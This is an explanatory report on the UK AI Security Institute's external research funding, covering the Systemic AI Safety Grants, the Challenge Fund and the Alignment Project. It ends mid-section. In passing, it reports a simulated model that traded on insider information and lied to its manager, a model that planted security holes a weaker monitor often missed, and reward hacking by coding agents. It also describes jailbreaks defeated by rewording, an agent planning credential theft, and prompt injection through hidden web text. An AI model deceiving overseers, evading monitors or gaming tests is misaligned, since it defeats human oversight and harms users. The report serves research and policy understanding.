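# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and the Alignment Project

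## The UK institute and why it began funding outside research, 2023 to 2024

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Since 2024 it has also launched three programmes that fund research outside government. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, launched in May 2024, offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society as AI spreads through it. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for open questions in AI security, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The largest programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025. It pools money from governments, philanthropies and companies to fund research on making AI reliably do what people intend. By February 2026 it had over £27 million and about 60 projects, according to the UK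 government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth, who became chair that June, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one AI researcher when he arrived.

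In November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute, the name it kept until February 2025. It stayed inside DSIT. The government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three jobs for it: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The research job included "convening external researchers", but the paper did not include a grant programme.

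The institute is not a regulator and has no authority over whether a company releases a model. Its early access to unreleased models depended on companies' promises. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that nine leading AI companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May.

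### What the staff do when they test a model

That team could not test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk. Two of the factors it considered were how much computing power had been used to train a model and how accessible the model was likely to be (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

The institute's staff first test a model automatically on large sets of questions, which gives a quick reading of what it knows. In one early exercise, they examined how a series of language models did on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Staff use such scores to decide where to send human experts, who spend much longer with the model on red-teaming, which means working through realistic scenarios and trying to break its defences. These defences were weak at the time. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that simple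 changes of wording got past them immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

A model can do well on an exam and still help a criminal no more than a search engine would. The institute therefore runs what it calls human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials. People who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a task with the help of AI, and staff measure whether the help made a difference. Some of the early evidence fell short of this standard. Cybersecurity experts at the firm Trail of Bits assessed how far language models could help a beginner carry out a cyber-attack, but they relied on their own judgement and had no comparison group of people working without a model. They concluded that a model might help with a limited number of tasks.

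The staff also test agents, meaning AI systems that make plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. In one demonstration at Bletchley, the research group METR gave an agent a single instruction, to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent drew up a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck trying to set up an email account to send it from.

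Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. They stressed that the tests are not safety certificates and that the institute withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

### Safeguards, alignment, control and systemic safety

The grant programmes divide AI safety into areas whose names are easy to mix up. Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to pay its bills.

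*Safeguards* are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. For example, a safeguard has worked when a model refuses a fraudster's request to draft a fake invoice from an electricity company.

*Alignment* means making AI systems that act as their developers and users intend and do not attempt harmful actions. An aligned assistant told to cut costs would look for a cheaper phone tariff, while a misaligned one might stop paying a supplier and report that it had settled the bill. Apollo Research, a safety research group, produced similar behaviour in a simulation. It put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and then passed it an insider tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and it frequently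 lied when its manager asked about the tip. The AI Safety Institute cautioned that this was a single staged example, which cannot show how often a deployed system would do the same.

*Control* means preventing harm from an AI system even if it attempts harmful actions. The firm's bank might hold every payment over £500 until a person approves it, so that a crooked transfer fails whatever the assistant intended. Redwood Research, another safety group, simulated a version in which the approver is also a machine. A strong model wrote code with deliberate security holes, and a weaker model checking the code missed them about half the time.

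Safeguards have to hold against people and control measures against the model itself, though they share some tools, such as automatic monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains why the institute also wants alignment. The institute believes that control stops working reliably beyond a certain level of AI capability because human checkers can no longer keep up, so more capable models have to be trustworthy to begin with.

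*Systemic AI safety* means protecting the institutions and infrastructure into which people deploy AI, rather than changing the model itself. For example, because AI can now clone voices, a bank can protect its customers by no longer accepting a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity. The UK government's announcement of the first grants, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, gives the similar example of research on curbing fake images through the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

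### How research money normally reaches a university

British academics who want public money for a project usually apply to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, rather than to a body like the institute. The Treasury allocates money to a government department, which passes a share to UKRI, and UKRI divides it among its nine councils. In 2024 the department was DSIT, so UKRI and the institute answered to the same ministry. (By July 2026 UKRI's *Our organisation* named a different one, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.) Seven of the councils cover academic disciplines, and the most relevant here is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The other two are Research England, which supports universities in England, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses.

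Universities receive this money as block grants, which go to whole institutions by formula, and as project grants, which go to particular pieces of research by competition. The British Academy's *Recurrent Research Funding Across United Kingdom* describes this arrangement by its usual name, the dual support system. In the financial year 2022 to 2023, UKRI spent about £2.2 billion on block funding in England and £1.5 billion on research and development grants, according to its *how we’re funded and how we allocate our funding*.

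The competition depends on peer review, in which other experts judge the proposal. EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* describes the usual process. Reviewers comment on an application, and where possible the applicant can read and answer the comments before a panel meets. The panel ranks the proposals. An EPSRC programme manager then works out how many the budget can fund, starting from the top of the list, and the remaining applicants get a rejection and a copy of the reviewers' comments.

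For the institute's first grants, EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the peer review and an expert panel made recommendations. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants, the institute then chose the winners itself, weighing the panel's advice against the aims of the programme. Funding decisions in an ordinary EPSRC round mostly follow the ranking of proposals. The institute, as a government body with its own policy questions, could instead prefer a proposal that answered one of them.

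The winners receive grants, which differ from other forms of funding mainly in who decides on the work and who owns the result. When a government department signs a contract, it specifies the product or service it is buying and the supplier has to deliver it, whereas a grant funds work that the researcher proposes. Holders of the systemic grants also own the intellectual property they create, provided they make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open-source licence.

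Unlike gifts, the institute's grants come with several conditions. For the Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a signed funding agreement, regular progress meetings and reports against milestones. Grantees normally receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on the work. An equity investor instead buys part of a company and hopes that the share will grow in value. Equity investment is part of only the Alignment Project, where private funders offer venture capital alongside the grants, as the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* explains.

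### The case for paying outsiders

In the institute's founding paper, the UK government accepted that there might be "fundamental limitations in the ability of evaluations to assess risks". Six months later, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) acknowledged that the institute's work so far had dealt with how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, but that the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which a model operates. The institute used cyber-attacks to illustrate the gap when it opened the grants programme to applications in October 2024. Its tests could show that a model was able to support an attack, but finding out whether critical infrastructure would withstand one, and how to strengthen it, required studying the infrastructure itself.

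Answering those questions also required people the institute did not have. It was asking what might go wrong when hospitals, schools and banks adopt AI, and a few dozen technical researchers, most of them busy with models, could not supply all the necessary knowledge of those sectors. The institute described this as "drawing upon the wider expert ecosystem" in universities, companies and civil society, rather than as a shortage. But in its guide for applicants, it acknowledged the limits of its own contacts and said it hoped to fund groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated".

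The institute already had 22 partner organisations by February 2024, but organisations such as Trail of Bits and Faculty AI were helping it answer its own questions about models. It used the grants to ask other people which questions mattered. The guide lists "crowdsource ideas" among the programme's initial goals, covering both what the risks are and which remedies to prioritise.

The remaining reason was to create a research community where hardly any existed. The institute called systemic AI safety an "emerging" field and planned regular meetings at which grantees would present unfinished work to one another and to officials. Its main criteria for the success of the first phase included building a shared understanding of the subject and finding promising directions for larger grants. Ilott and Leung wanted "orders of magnitude more research by others". To encourage such research, the institute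 not only made grants but also offered a bounty for new evaluations and gave away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests.

Ministers also justified the grants by pointing to the benefits of AI, and they emphasised this more after the change of government in July 2024. In May, the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had mentioned the benefits but presented the grants as the next phase of a safety plan. Tests for models were in place, and the next step was to make AI safe across society. In October, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the benefits first. In it, Donelan's Labour successor, Peter Kyle, began with the wish to speed up AI adoption and described the grants as a way to earn the public trust that this would need. The listed risks were much the same as before, with deepfakes and cyber-attacks at the top.

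All this makes a good case for studying how society copes with AI, but it is less clear why a body that tests models should fund the work. UKRI already had the reviewers and far more money. The £8.5 million is under 0.6% of what UKRI spent on research and development grants in 2022 to 2023 alone. The institute's best argument was its position inside government. It promised grantees regular contact with its programme officers, and it expected that officials could quickly take up any tools the research produced. That expectation was plausible but still unproven in 2024.

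The argument about gaps in testing also applied to research beyond systemic safety. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute listed "novel approaches to AI alignment" among its planned research and said it would support outside researchers as well as its own. The first grants excluded alignment because they were for work on society's defences rather than on the models. Academics could not get alignment funding from the institute until 2025.

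## The Systemic AI Safety Grants, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, academics could get funding to study the wider world in which AI models are used. Michelle Donelan announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants, worth up to £8.5 million, on 22 May at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain hosted with South Korea. Applications opened that October for a first phase worth £4 million, and the institute chose 20 projects. The government had promised further phases, but there seems to be no public record that any opened.

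### Small grants first

According to the UK government, Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute, led the programme with Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who joined on secondment. The AI Safety Institute at first called the awards "fast grants". It planned to fund many small projects quickly, then develop the most promising into longer ones, possibly with more money.

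When applications opened on 15 October, the UK government said the institute aimed to fund around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, or £4 million if all 20 received the maximum. The remaining £4.5 million would become available "in due course". The official listing, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, gave researchers 12 months to spend the money and described the work as exploratory. A £200,000 grant probably covers one or two researchers for a year plus overheads, so each project could be expected to produce little more than a study or a prototype.

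### Where the model stops and society starts

The grants were for protecting society rather than changing the model, and the AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with an example about misinformation. A project to build people's trust in legitimate digital content, even while AI output is often unreliable, is in scope, but fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) to make its answers more factual is not.

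Work on trust is attractive partly because its results don't depend on any particular model. If a newspaper finds a way to prove that its photographs are real, the method still works when a new image generator comes out.

The institute also wanted applicants to focus on the next two to five years, and was less interested in highly advanced abilities that might take much longer to develop. It thought it plausible that during this period more of the economy would adopt AI, and that models would act on their users' behalf, adapt to their tastes and beliefs, and increasingly interact with one another. A project could study how some part of society was vulnerable, collect data that nobody had yet, or propose and test a remedy.

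Five of the suggested topics concerned the whole economy. One was monitoring, where the institute asked which parts of society AI would affect most and how people who notice a risk could alert those able to act on it. It thought researchers might borrow methods from epidemiology, climate science and finance, where stress tests and scenario exercises are routine. Another topic was markets, particularly how insurers could price both everyday harms to specific communities and very rare, very large catastrophes.

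The agents topic covered infrastructure that society might need once AI systems act with little supervision, such as identifiers, somewhat like number plates, and logs of each agent's actions. The institute also wanted researchers to test theories about collusion between agents in real sectors. Its list of governance tools included circuit breakers, meaning software that automatically halts a process when something goes wrong.

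The last cross-cutting topic was reliance. People can rely on AI too much, either by acting on wrong answers or by having no fallback when the system suddenly becomes unavailable. They can also rely on it too little and miss its benefits. The institute used this topic to give applicants an example of a good problem statement. In that example, more and more people ask chatbots for legal and medical advice, but public bodies don't know how many, have no standard measure of how much reliance is appropriate, and have no detailed scenarios of how heavy use would affect either profession. Existing tests such as MedQA and LegalBench can't provide the missing information because they measure what models can do rather than how people use them.

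Ten further topics each covered one sector: democracy and media; education; the labour market; health and biosecurity; finance and insurance; law; emergency services; transport; food, water and energy; and communications technology. Some suggestions were much more concrete than others. Under education, the institute mostly asked for evidence, while under health it proposed AI tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Under finance, it worried that AI trading agents might collude or trade on inside information without any human intending it.

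### The rules on who could apply

A project lead had to work for an organisation in the UK, either a research body already eligible for UKRI funding or a company, charity or other non-academic body eligible for government subsidies. The AI Safety Institute did not accept applicants without an employer to host them. Each person could lead only one application and co-lead one other, but a university could submit any number.

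Researchers abroad could be co-leads if they made a major intellectual contribution, but they could not take over if the UK lead stepped down. At most 30% of a project's cost could go to international partners, or £60,000 of a full-sized grant. UKRI paid the whole award to the UK organisation, which passed on the foreign share and had to run its own checks on the partner. This kept one UK organisation answerable for all the money. It also left the applicant with most of the paperwork of an international collaboration for a one-year grant, which may partly explain why only two of the 20 winning projects list an overseas institution. One involves McGill University and the research institute Mila, both in Montreal, and the other Queensland University of Technology.

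The institute encouraged academics to bring in companies and civil society groups as project partners or subcontractors. Project partners were expected to contribute money or effort rather than claim funding. UKRI normally covers 80% of the full cost of subcontracted work.

### From 300 applications to 20 grants

Applicants had until 26 November 2024 to submit a proposal. They only had to include an approximate budget, which reduced the work for the large majority whose proposals were rejected.

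*Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, reports more than 300 applications. More than 150 reviewers from outside UKRI and the institute read the proposals in a stage called the sift, which left 82. The institute had promised applicants the result by mid-December, so the reviewers had about three weeks.

The 82 then had until 9 January to supply a detailed budget, information about their partners and anything else UKRI needed for its background checks. An expert panel judged them on merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, a member of EPSRC's council and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. The institute made the final choice of 20. About one application in four passed the sift, and roughly one in 15 won a grant.

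The timetable called for decisions by mid-January and a start on 5 February 2025, ten weeks after the deadline. That justified the name "fast grants", at least on paper. (The announcement of the winners carries the institute's new name, so it came out no earlier than the middle of February.)

The institute was free to depart from the panel's advice, but it is unclear how far it did so. The announcement lists the leads, organisations and titles of the 20 winning projects but not the panel's ranking, so readers can't tell whether these were the panel's top 20. It also doesn't list the size of each award, so the total may have been somewhat less than £4 million.

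In May 2024 the government named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner in delivering the programme. By October the only named partners were EPSRC and Innovate UK, and the Turing Institute later won one of the 20 grants. Nothing suggests that it helped choose the winners.

### Did the institute draw lots?

The institute warned applicants that it might use partial randomisation at the sift, an unusual step that means choosing at random between applications that reviewers cannot confidently tell apart.

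Suppose that 300 applications compete for 82 places in front of the panel, and that reviewers rate 50 as clearly good, 150 as clearly weak and 100 as somewhere in between. (The sizes of these three groups are invented.) The 50 go through, the 150 drop out, and a computer draws the remaining 32 at random from the middle 100. Funders more often hold the lottery at the end, among applications near the funding cutoff. A lottery at the sift can eliminate a good application before the panel sees it, although the panel can still reject a weak one that gets through.

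Avin, who led the programme, had been thinking about lotteries for years. His *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) starts from complaints that peer review is expensive and unreliable. Avin answered the objection that a lottery will fund worse projects by arguing that what matters is how much research eventually improves people's lives, that this changes over time, and that reviewers are biased towards what is familiar now. Some randomness can counteract that bias. His *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) reviews three funding schemes that had adopted lotteries, two in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, all meant for novel ideas. This reasoning suggests that a lottery would suit a new field such as systemic AI safety, in which nobody has much of a track record.

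The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) later reported on simulations and trials of partial randomisation, and concluded that the evidence so far was "insufficient" to call the method highly impactful or effective. The unit is a small team that studies how research funding works, and it sits across DSIT and UKRI, the two bodies behind the systemic grants.

Lotteries also seem to do little to reduce bias against certain applicants, which was one hope for them. UKRI (2025) compared Pushing the Frontiers, a Natural Environment Research Council scheme that uses partial randomisation, with the council's earlier schemes. Women, disabled applicants and applicants from ethnic minorities did worse under both. The gap was slightly narrower under the new scheme, but the difference depended heavily on who was drawn. The analysts noted that this was predictable, because a lottery within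 the middle band cannot correct bias in how reviewers sort applications into bands.

Coe makes a more basic complaint in *Metascience comes of age*, an article for the higher education site Wonkhe. Coe argues that reviewers who score two applications 0.2 of a mark apart have still found some difference between them, and that a funder who ignores 0.2 could as easily ignore one mark, or ten. This argument isn't very strong, because a funder can reasonably ignore differences that a new set of reviewers would be likely to reverse, and the unit's own data suggest which differences those are. In a separate trial, the unit measured how well reviewers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.4 with three reviewers per application and 0.7 with nine. When agreement is as low as 0.4, a gap of 0.2 marks may well be noise, while a gap of ten is much less likely to be.

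The same data also suggest that hiring more reviewers could be an alternative to the lottery. But, as Coe says, nine reviewers per application are very hard to find. The systemic grants had around 150 reviewers and 300 applications, so nine reviews per application would have required each reviewer to assess 18 proposals in three weeks.

It is unclear whether the institute drew lots. In its announcement, it credited the reviewers with the shortlist and didn't mention chance, which is weak evidence against a lottery. The Metascience Unit didn't name the schemes when it summarised its trials.

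### The 20 projects

The institute described seven themes in the portfolio but did not say which projects belonged to each. The table assigns projects to themes based on their titles, so a few placements are debatable.

| Theme | Projects and organisations |
|---|---|
| How AI systems make decisions | Hard choices and the "parity model" (Oxford) |
| Workers and public servants | Safe use of AI in the public sector (Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin); skills for working with AI-run machinery (King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics); workplace responses to AI risk (Queen Mary) |
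| Misinformation | Disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); AI agents for checking information (Oxford, McGill, Mila) |
| High-stakes sectors | Learning from AI incidents (Nottingham); language models in clinics (Newton's Tree); investment strategies (Edinburgh); AI in judicial decisions (Ulster); high-hazard workplaces (Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square); synthetic data for self-driving vehicles (Coventry); resilience and accountability (East Anglia, Sussex) |
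| AI infrastructure | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); confidential running of AI models (Imperial); agents in telecoms networks (Leeds) |
| Privacy | Working out where a photograph was taken (Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology); AI in wearable devices (Glasgow, Edinburgh) |
| How agents interact | Competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh); cooperation between generative agents (King's College London) |

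Universities are listed first for 17 of the 20 projects. The other three list the Turing Institute, the healthcare company Newton's Tree and the Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator. The AI Security Institute had hoped to reach groups that it didn't know or had underrated. Grants to Coventry, Ulster and East Anglia may count towards that aim, but Oxford, which was already well known, won three.

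The funded projects don't match the programme's publicity very closely. Only two deal mainly with misinformation, although the publicity emphasised deepfakes and cyber-attacks. No title mentions defending power stations, hospitals or banks against hackers who use AI, and most of the security projects are about securing AI systems themselves. Emergency services, food and water, and biosecurity were suggested topics but don't appear in any title either, although the work on high-hazard workplaces may touch on some of them.

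The institute also seems to have applied its scope rule loosely. Alignment was formally out of scope, but the institute funded some very similar work. The "parity model" project takes its name from the philosophical idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equal, as may be true of careers in law and music. The institute grouped this work under improvements to AI decision theory that would lead to "safer and more aligned choices". This work concerns the AI system's behaviour, and it is hard to see how it differs in kind from making a model more factual. The Oxford project on agents that operate computers promised to evaluate and certify the agents, which is close to the institute's own testing.

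### Published results

At least one paper is linked to the Oxford project. Adel Bibi, one of the project's leads, acknowledged a "UK AISI Fast Grant", wording that matches the programme's original name, in *MIP against Agent*, which is about malicious image patches that hijack computer-operating AI agents. The paper dates from March 2025, about a month after the grants were due to start, so much of the work was probably done before the funding began.

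Carl Macrae at Nottingham set out to develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The project addresses the institute's question of how warnings reach the people who can act on them. Its findings do not appear to be public yet.

The Turing Institute's study of disinformation is much better documented. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, confirmed that the systemic grants were funding the project and gave some early findings. Sam Stockwell and two colleagues at the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security led the work, and the final report came out in February 2026.

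The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and ran a simulated security incident involving AI. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI helped spread false or inflammatory material. The earliest was the murder of three girls in Southport, which led to riots across the UK, and the latest was the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

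*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) traces such material from its creation onward. After the Southport attack, people circulated AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. After the Bondi Beach attack, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image of a survivor apparently staging his injuries, and it drew more than 10 million views. The people who make such material don't always mean harm. When the FBI released blurry photographs of a suspect in the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur detectives sharpened them with AI tools, which invented details and in some versions changed the shape of the man's face.

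A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the Southport suspect, and extremist groups used rumours of this sort to organise protests against Muslims. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, the researchers found that whoever set up the site had used a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. They concluded that much of this material was produced to earn advertising money, so they wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look at the financial incentives in its planned consultation on fraudulent advertising.

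Finally, people consume the material, and many now do so by asking a chatbot what is going on. A chatbot can answer questions about past events from its training data, but for an attack that happened an hour ago it has to search the internet, where it may find mostly rumours and viral posts. It then repeats them confidently to a user who wanted to check whether they were true. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, identified old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also accepted a deepfake image from Bondi Beach as authentic and dismissed a real police video of a London protest as fake, a false claim that got two million views.

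These cases show convincingly that AI turns up at every stage of a modern crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes crises worse, which is what a government would most want to know. The researchers collected crises in which AI played a role, so the cases cannot show how often AI made no difference, or whether the same lies would have spread as far without it. Some of the numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. After a driver rammed a crowd at Liverpool's football victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant came from inauthentic accounts. Stockwell counts this among the threats from automated accounts, but an account can be fake without using AI. The most direct comparison, which Stockwell took from other researchers, is that during the Southport riots, xenophobic AI-generated material with violent narratives was three times more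 likely to be viewed than non-synthetic content. Even that difference could reflect who posted the material or how violent it was.

The recommendations are closer to the spirit of the scope rule than some of the other projects, because none of them requires a more accurate model. The researchers asked the government for a crisis plan specific to AI, with indicators, thresholds for escalating, and agreed ways of sharing data with AI companies. They wanted chatbots to show a pop-up during a live incident warning that their answers may be unreliable. They also asked the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set up channels for companies to share intelligence about threats.

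Stockwell also looked for ways AI could help. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send a link to a chatbot that compares it with material fact-checkers have already examined, and can pass it to a human if there is no match. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another chatbot, DebunkBot, argues with people about conspiracy theories. In a test with 2,000 believers, it reduced their confidence in the theories by 20%, and some of the effect lasted up to two months. This probably wouldn't carry over to the first hours of a crisis, because DebunkBot draws on extensive existing knowledge about each theory, and hardly any facts were available after Southport.

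### What became of the other £4.5 million

Besides funding the 20 projects for their findings, the institute wanted them to help it identify promising remedies that it could promote in later phases. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists this as one of the goals for phase one.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's grants page still described the 20 projects as under way and didn't mention a second phase. The page may not have been current, since it also still had an invitation to register for a webinar held the previous June. But there seems to be no announcement of a second phase elsewhere, and no public account of the remaining £4.5 million. Most likely the institute quietly dropped the idea. If so, it didn't break a firm commitment, because Donelan had originally offered "up to" £8.5 million, but the programme lost the stage that the first grants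 were supposed to prepare for.

The money may have gone into the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened just as the first systemic projects were starting. This is only a guess, based on the sums and the timing.

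## The Challenge Fund, 2025

On 5 March 2025 the institute opened the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme for research on AI security. Less than three weeks earlier, Peter Kyle had changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The fund was the first grant programme to start under the new name, so its priorities are some evidence of whether more than the name changed.

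### From safety to security

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or make child sexual abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would cooperate with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

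The government was inconsistent about how much of this was new. It called the announcement a "reset", but in the same press release Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also kept one of the institute's older concerns in its remit, accepting that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them. Kyle said in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament the same day, that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always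 focussed on".

Critics disagreed that so little had changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the change put civil society's concerns out of scope and left people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge decisions about it. It also points out that ministers set up the institute without legislation. This helps explain how Kyle could announce a new focus in a speech and write to Parliament about it afterwards. The paper counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months, but the second seems to be the formal adoption of the first.

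Kyle's letter answers part of this objection, because the government hadn't abandoned work on bias. But the institute could test some models before release, and the letter didn't give the teams working on bias the same access.

### Did the change reach the grants?

None of the 15 topics that the institute suggested for the systemic grants in 2024 was devoted to bias, so the new remit removed little from that programme.

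The larger difference is that the fund added three priorities that concern the model or the protections around it, areas the institute had ruled out of scope a few months earlier. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* summarises all four priorities in the guide for applicants: safeguards against misuse, control, alignment, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Only resilience continued the work of the systemic grants. Education, the labour market and the courts no longer had their own headings, although the institute still welcomed innovative proposals outside its priorities.

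The grants changed, but not quite in the way Kyle's announcement suggested. Weapons, fraud and child abuse all involve a person misusing AI, whereas half of the fund's priorities, control and alignment, concern AI systems that might cause harm without any criminal being involved. The institute also had plans for alignment research a year before it was renamed. When the fund opened, soon after ministers had removed "Safety" from the institute's name, Hogarth described alignment and human oversight as key open questions in "technical AI safety".

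The new name probably affected the fund's publicity more than its contents. The UK government presented the programme as part of a "renewed security focus", but also as a way to build public trust and get businesses to adopt AI faster, much as it had done with the systemic grants in October.

### What researchers could propose

Each grant was worth between £50,000 and £200,000, so £5 million could pay for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. Academic institutions and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, whereas the systemic grants had required a lead in the UK. Companies could lead systemic projects but were not invited to apply to the Challenge Fund.

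The AI Security Institute described a gap between what AI can do and the protections available. It named the Challenge Fund as one of its ways to close that gap and said what research it wanted.

Under safeguards, the institute started with models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can defend such a model in layers. Besides refusal training, it can monitor conversations as they happen, reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users, and quickly fix newly found weaknesses. The institute wanted better versions of all these, and defences against people who bypass them, such as dishonest employees, or customers who use the company's fine-tuning service to retrain the model.

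Most of the layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy that nobody monitors and train it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The institute asked for methods that would prevent misuse even then or, failing that, help society withstand it.

Safeguards also have to protect honest users from third parties. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, the page may contain hidden text instructing the assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the assistant can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. The malicious images that Oxford researchers studied with support from a systemic grant exploit a similar weakness. Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data or weights.

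For research on control, the institute wanted safety measures that would still work if an AI system deliberately tried to defeat them, and realistic ways to test those measures.

Under alignment, the institute listed three problems that researchers would have to solve together. The first is how to reward a model for good work when the work is too complicated for people to judge, as a very long computer program might be. The second is that training always leaves some errors. Scattered errors may be tolerable, but researchers need some guarantee that the errors don't form a pattern that works against people's intentions once the model is in use. The third is that people will probably need help from AI to supervise AI, so they have to make sure the assisting model performs as well as it can.

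Proposed solutions are hard to test because ordinary tests rely on a person who knows the right answers. The institute suggested experiments that imitate imperfect supervision, such as sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts then check how well the supervision worked. The institute also wanted to know which parts of alignment research could be done by AI systems. One obstacle is reward hacking, as when a coding agent passes the tests without solving the problem.

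Societal resilience was a new name for much the same subject as systemic AI safety. In its research agenda, the institute describes the area as the risks that emerge when people deploy advanced AI widely and it interacts with the economy and society. The institute's grants page used the same three examples, financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, to introduce both programmes. The overlap slightly strengthens the guess that the Challenge Fund replaced the second phase of systemic grants, although it must have left much less money for the subject, which now shared the fund with three others.

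### Selection by the institute's own staff

The institute ran the Challenge Fund itself rather than through UKRI. According to the institute, applicants first used the government's online grants portal to submit an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, a short form that covered the idea and a rough budget. The institute aimed to tell them within two to four weeks whether they were on the shortlist.

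The institute then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal. This usually took about two weeks and ended with a full application. The institute would decide on it within another four weeks. A researcher could get a decision eight to ten weeks after submitting a first form. Grantees would have a first project meeting within two weeks of signing a funding agreement.

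Unlike in an ordinary EPSRC competition, applicants could therefore use expert advice to rewrite their proposals before the final decision. This seems well suited to a new field. A mathematician might have the right technique for an alignment problem but not know which version of the problem matters, and a sponsor could quickly explain that.

The process became less independent, because the institute's staff now drew up the shortlist and helped write the proposals, and the institute also made the awards. Its published description doesn't mention outside reviewers. A sponsor who has spent two weeks improving a proposal may also judge it more favourably than an outsider would, and applicants have an obvious reason to shape their proposals around their sponsor's interests. The institute evidently thought the arrangement worked, because it used sponsors again in the Alignment Project.

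The Challenge Fund had no common deadline, and its timetable started afresh with each submission, so the institute couldn't rank all the proposals together the way EPSRC does. It had to decide in spring whether a proposal was good enough without knowing what would arrive in summer. Early applicants may have faced a lower standard than late applicants, or a higher standard if the institute was saving its money.

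The institute asked for clear routes to practical impact and for research that would not happen without the grant. It makes sense to avoid paying for work that someone else would have funded, but it is hard to check whether a project depends on the grant, and every applicant has a reason to say that it does. Besides the money, grantees would work with the institute's experts, and some would receive computing power. The institute might also use their methods in its tests of real models.

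### Payment at the end, and then monthly

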